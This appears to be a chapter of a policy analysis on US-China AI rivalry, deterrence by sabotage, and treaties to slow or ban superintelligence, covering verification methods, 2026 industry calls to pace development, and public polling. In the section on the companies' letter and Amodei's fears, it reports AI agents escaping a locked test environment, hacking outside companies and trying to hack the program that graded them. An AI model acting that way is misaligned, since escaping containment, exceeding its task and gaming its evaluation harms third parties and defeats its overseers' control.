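Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that attacking a rival's AI project would make sense. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war five times as bad as domination, and expects a 50 per cent chance of domination if it does nothing. If an attack were sure to stop the rival's project, the government should accept up to a 10 per cent risk that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the limit would be about 5 per cent. If the government expected only a 5 per cent chance of domination, the limit would be 1 per cent even for an attack that was sure to work. Preventive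 war therefore makes sense only to a government that is quite confident both that it is about to lose and that an attack would help.

Few governments are likely to have that confidence soon. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that America was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Disbelief in superintelligence thus makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. Warnings that the first superintelligence will rule the world could make governments more careful but preventive war more likely.

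Nuclear weapons also weaken the threat behind MAIM. In 2018 the American government said it might use them in response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case America could ignore their threats. The danger would be greatest if America wrongly thought China was bluffing.

War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries might both expect to win a war because one had secretly compromised the other's computers. A weaker country might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. In a crisis, even limited sabotage of a data centre could look like the start of a larger attack. A nuclear war might kill fewer people than an escaped superintelligence, but neither side would have won the AI race.

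### Taiwan as a trigger

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. A blockade or invasion could therefore slow American AI without an attack on American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China would have less to lose than America, because export controls already keep many of these chips out of China.

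But American companies could keep using the chips they already had. Cutting off new ones would do more to slow a project that still needed years of expansion than to stop one on the verge of superintelligence. A government planning to use Taiwan this way would have to act early, when it would be least sure that the danger was real.

The more likely danger is that a crisis over Taiwan begins for other reasons and the AI race makes it worse. Rendall and colleagues think the race would make such a crisis more likely to turn into war, because the island's factories would matter more to both America and China. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in America would seem less far-fetched. The decision to sabotage might then depend little on how advanced the AI was.

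### What governments have done with the idea

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as its policy or formally rejected it by late 2026. Its proponents predicted in the TIME essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that it would become "the default regime" as countries recognised the danger. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither America nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat was approaching.

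Abecassis asks why states have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects, apart from measures such as export controls. Their leaders may not think superintelligence is close enough to be worth a confrontation. Governments also have reasons to keep sabotage secret, so the lack of public cases is much better evidence against open threats than against covert interference.

MAIM's supporters see it partly as a way to reach an agreement. A credible threat of sabotage reduces what a country can gain by racing alone, so it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would probably rather let rivals see their projects than enter an all-out race that each side treated as a national emergency. But Delaney thinks that even if America and China reached that point, the arrangement could last for years only with sound verification. Without it,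 each side would be tempted to restart in secret before the other did.

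## Agreements to slow or stop

If a superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who built it, the obvious policy is to build it more slowly or not at all. A country that slows or stops alone gets only part of the benefit, because a rival's project could still kill its citizens. People who fear a shared catastrophe therefore mostly want agreements, though they disagree about how many countries need to join and how much each should give up.

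### Four ways to hold back

In a unilateral slowdown, a company or country holds back regardless of what its rivals do. In a conditional slowdown, it holds back only while others do too, or only while it is still ahead. A treaty between the leading states would bind America and China, and a worldwide ban would also cover countries too far behind to be dangerous today.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the American and Chinese projects each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of killing everyone over the next ten years, and all other countries' projects together carry 2 per cent.

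| Policy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 21% |
| America holds back alone | 12% |
| America holds back only if China does | 2% if China agrees, 21% if it refuses |
| Treaty between America and China | 2% if both comply |
| Worldwide ban | 0% if everyone complies |

The second row assumes China carries on as before, although it might speed up to take the lead or slow down because it had less to copy. The 2 per cent in the treaty row would grow as chips became cheaper and algorithms improved. A treaty between two countries might therefore be enough for some years, but it would eventually have to include others.

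### What campaigners and researchers propose

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent AGI, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks this combination, such as a system that excels at designing drugs but can do little else.

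He proposes four measures. Developers would have to report how much computation they use to train and run AI. Governments would set hard caps on both, because a system that runs very fast can be dangerous even if training it took relatively little computation. Anyone who built AI with all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had not been careless. Developers would also need strong evidence that the most capable systems were safe before building them. Aguirre thinks governments can enforce the caps through the few companies that make AI chips, partly with security features built into the chips. Countries could start with their own laws and agree on international limits later.

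The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. They could agree partly because the statement leaves out contentious questions, such as who would enforce the ban and what would happen to a country that ignored it.

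Researchers at MIRI tried to fill in those details a month later with a draft international agreement. America and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and move any group of more than 16 advanced chips into registered facilities. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating on the agreement easier. People could keep using existing models.

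The ban might last for decades. Its drafters accept that it would sacrifice useful AI and America's technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. They do not expect governments to adopt the ban soon, so they also suggest stages that could lead to it.

### How inspectors could check

Verifying an agreement would start with the chips, because training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips and very few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips. If manufacturers reported the buyer of every chip, inspectors could keep a register and visit the owners to check that the chips were still there. They could still miss chips hidden or smuggled before the register began. China would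 also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

Governments could look for unregistered chips by searching satellite images for large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and by checking electricity records. The table shows what they would be looking for. It assumes that each chip is an Nvidia H100, does about 400 trillion useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Newer chips are faster, so anyone cheating would need fewer.

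| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 10 months |

A hidden site with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as a small city, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice it. A site with 1,000 chips would use no more than some large office buildings do. Satellites and power records could therefore help enforce a loose limit of 10^27 operations, but a limit as strict as MIRI's would also require knowing where nearly every chip is.

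Inspectors would also have to check how owners used their registered chips, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Training usually involves much more traffic between chips, which inspectors could measure. They could also ask a company for records of its computations and repeat a random sample of those computations. If the company had falsified 5 per cent of its records, a sample of 50 would expose it 92 per cent of the time. But the records might reveal commercial or military secrets, so companies and governments would resist sharing them.

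None of this would reveal much about research on better algorithms, which a small team can do with few chips. An agreement would depend on spies and whistleblowers to detect that research. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If fear of prison lowers each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of any report falls to 18 per cent. Whistleblowing would therefore probably work better in America than in China, which is a good reason for American officials to insist on other checks too.

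Verification does not have to be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's example, America should hold back if it is at least 90 per cent sure that China will not build superintelligence. If there is a 30 per cent chance that China tries to cheat, and inspectors would catch and stop 80 per cent of attempts, America can be 94 per cent sure. If inspectors would stop only 60 per cent, America can be 88 per cent sure, just below the threshold.

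### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A limit on computation works only while building dangerous AI takes a lot of computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was falling by roughly a factor of three each year. Nobody knows how much superintelligence would need, but suppose it would take 10^28 operations today. The table shows how long each of two limits would prevent it.

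| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 | 23 years | 6 years |
| By a factor of 3 | 8 years | 2 years |
| By a factor of 10 | 4 years | 1 year |

This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. A ban that slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5 would nearly triple the time either limit lasted. But if AI systems were already doing much of the research, progress could be faster than in the past and either limit could fail within a few years. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Chip limits can allow more time for safety research, but they probably can't prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

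### The letter from inside the companies

AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

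A week later, on 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

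The signers wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not yet ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI went slightly further, predicting in a statement that the world will need to pace AI at some point (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Supporting a slowdown at an unspecified future date is easy, but the signers had a practical reason to ask early, because tools such as verification take years to develop.

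### Amodei's two fears

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for AI progress to slow immediately. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also said the OpenAI agents had shown what a large group of misaligned systems might do when they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

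He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against pausing too early, but it doesn't establish when to pause, because by the same reasoning researchers could learn still more by waiting for even stronger models.

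His plan has three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

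Bauschard also quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies avoid, and could militarily dominate democracies even if they kept control of their AI. Amodei therefore thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. If that lead is four to eight months, they could gain at most that much time for safety work, less than the year or two he hoped for. To get more time, they would need to extend their lead, reach an agreement with China, or have China slow down because it had less to copy.

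Bauschard objects that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes it will obey the Chinese state. The objection is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities.

### How the other companies and Trump responded

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. This suggests that the companies might be in a trust dilemma, since each said it would accept restraint if the others did. But saying so required little of them, because none had to slow down until a law or an agreement made the others do the same.

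Some critics doubted that the companies should decide how fast AI development goes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that an unregulated race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei was sincere, a company in the lead has an obvious interest in deciding how fast others may go.

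Trump rejected new limits, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Congress as in no hurry either.

On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators with real access could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the accord did not require anyone to slow down.

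### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump had hosted Xi Jinping in Washington a few days before the accord. The two governments agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The dialogue is officially called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and its next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply negotiations about superintelligence in particular.

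Trump and Xi did not agree at their summit to limit AI training or allow inspections. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). They also did not settle their wider competition over technology, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

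The incident channel could still help if an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, because a quick call might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered the attack. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. A government could also keep quiet about an embarrassing accident, because the channel gives neither side a way to check.

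### Amodei's November proposals and Sacks's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed an American law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks, accept independent tests and audits, host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next one. The government would have the legal power to block dangerous training or releases. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

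VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new generation of models every four months, and each generation helps build the next, adding the whole wait to the cycle would lengthen it to six or seven months and slow progress by 33 to 43 per cent. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers could do useful work with older models during the wait. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, a small unilateral slowdown.

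Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo on the same day. They want companies to agree on how far AI may surpass humans and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

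David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. He argued that big companies could easily afford the fixed costs of complying, while businesses with many small custom models could not. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as Illinois did with its audits. But small models that anyone can download and modify can also be dangerous, so an exemption would leave some risks uncovered.

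Amodei's position on other laws does not fit the accusation well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz's complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate and that its success encourages others to race.

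By early December Congress had passed no law to slow AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Congress that convenes in January may be more willing to regulate than the last one, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill will have to survive a veto from the Trump administration, which prefers light rules. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

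### Would rivals cheat?

States sometimes cheat on arms agreements. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret programme to make them. Western governments had little solid evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Thousands of people had kept the secret for well over a decade, so it is risky to rely too much on whistleblowers.

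The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections. A later agreement on nuclear missiles did, and from 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside a missile factory in the other country. Large groups of AI chips are easier to find than germs in a laboratory, so an AI treaty with inspections could plausibly do better than the biological weapons treaty. It would be harder to enforce than the missile treaty, because a stolen model fits on a few disks and computers used for permitted work can also do forbidden work.

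Inspectors would also have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a hidden project needed two years and inspectors usually found such projects within one, the other side would have time to protest and resume its own work. If better algorithms cut the project to three months, even reliable inspectors might find it too late. The case for starting a treaty soon is therefore stronger than the case for waiting until superintelligence is close.

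### Would a pause give China the lead?

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would benefit America's rival. This is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause.

Chris Hyams replies in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) that China would probably slow down too. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a campaign group for AI guardrails, points out that Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and learn a lot from American models. He also cites the head of China's Ministry of State Security, who argued in September that AI threatens the party's rule and needs more control. Hyams is probably right that Chinese progress would slow, but it would not stop if about half of it is homegrown.

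A treaty that stopped both countries at the same time would not let China overtake America. But China would be agreeing to stay behind, so its leaders could demand something in return, such as access to American chips or a share of the benefits of existing AI. An American government that wanted to keep its lead might refuse, even if the treaty would make both countries safer.

Some preparations are useful to both camps. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both developing verification technology and extending America's lead over China. A longer lead would give Washington more time and bargaining power. But the two aims can conflict, because China has less reason to trust an offer to stop if it expects to fall further behind.

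### Thiel's fear of the enforcer

The investor Peter Thiel thinks attempts to prevent extinction could be worse than the risk itself. In an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025, he argued that people who fear extinction tend to favour a world government strong enough to prevent it, and that such a government could become a permanent tyranny. He also put the argument in biblical terms, suggesting that the Antichrist could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon.

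A body that could stop anyone from building superintelligence might have to watch every laboratory and overpower any government that disobeyed. Nobody would be strong enough to remove it if it abused its power. People would then have avoided extinction and domination by a rival, but the enforcer would dominate them instead.

How much power an enforcer needs depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. As long as such a project needs tens of thousands, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of data centres and leave everyone else alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world without an army of its own. If better algorithms made superintelligence possible on a few ordinary computers, a permanent ban would require a kind of surveillance that no free country has accepted. Thiel's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting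 many decades than against a short one.

If America and China each kept their own inspectors and weapons under a treaty, neither could use it to rule the other. They could still dominate everyone else, especially if they reserved the right to attack a data centre in a country that had never signed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with broader legitimacy, working with the United Nations, should have the authority to certify and restrict dangerous systems. That would give smaller countries more say, but it would also move closer to the world government that Thiel fears.

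Thiel's worry is a good reason to limit an enforcer's powers, make them expire and prevent any single government from controlling them. It is a weaker reason to race, because the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain far more power than a treaty inspector and would have no treaty constraining it.

### What the public says

Most Americans seem to want AI companies to be more careful, though the answers depend on the question.

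| Survey | People asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 American adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, summer 2024 | About 1,000 Americans | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety rules and testing, or build it as fast as possible to beat China | 50% restrict, 23% race |
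| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

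Two of the four organisations campaign for more caution, and Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and reducing them, though hardly anyone likes the idea of reducing them. Neither Gallup nor the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safety. Someone could reasonably support rules that slow AI a little and still oppose a moratorium that China ignored.

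Newsweek also reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Even Amodei's critics in the White House could claim to support some guardrails, so the first figure is weak evidence of support for a slowdown. The second suggests that voters may share Karpf's doubts about letting the companies set their own pace.

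There is some evidence that wording affects support for a pause. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 58 to 61 per cent supported one, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities described the pause more neutrally and found support 7 to 10 points lower. The AI Policy Institute mentioned China in its question and still found that racing was unpopular, but it also described the alternative in attractive terms and assumed that America was ahead.

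Comparing separate surveys cannot show how much mentioning China or extinction changes people's minds, because the questions also differed in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people to read about China's progress, the risk of extinction, both or neither, then ask them all whether they would support the same treaty. It would also help to ask whether they would still support it if inspectors could catch only some cheating, since that is the kind of treaty governments could actually sign.
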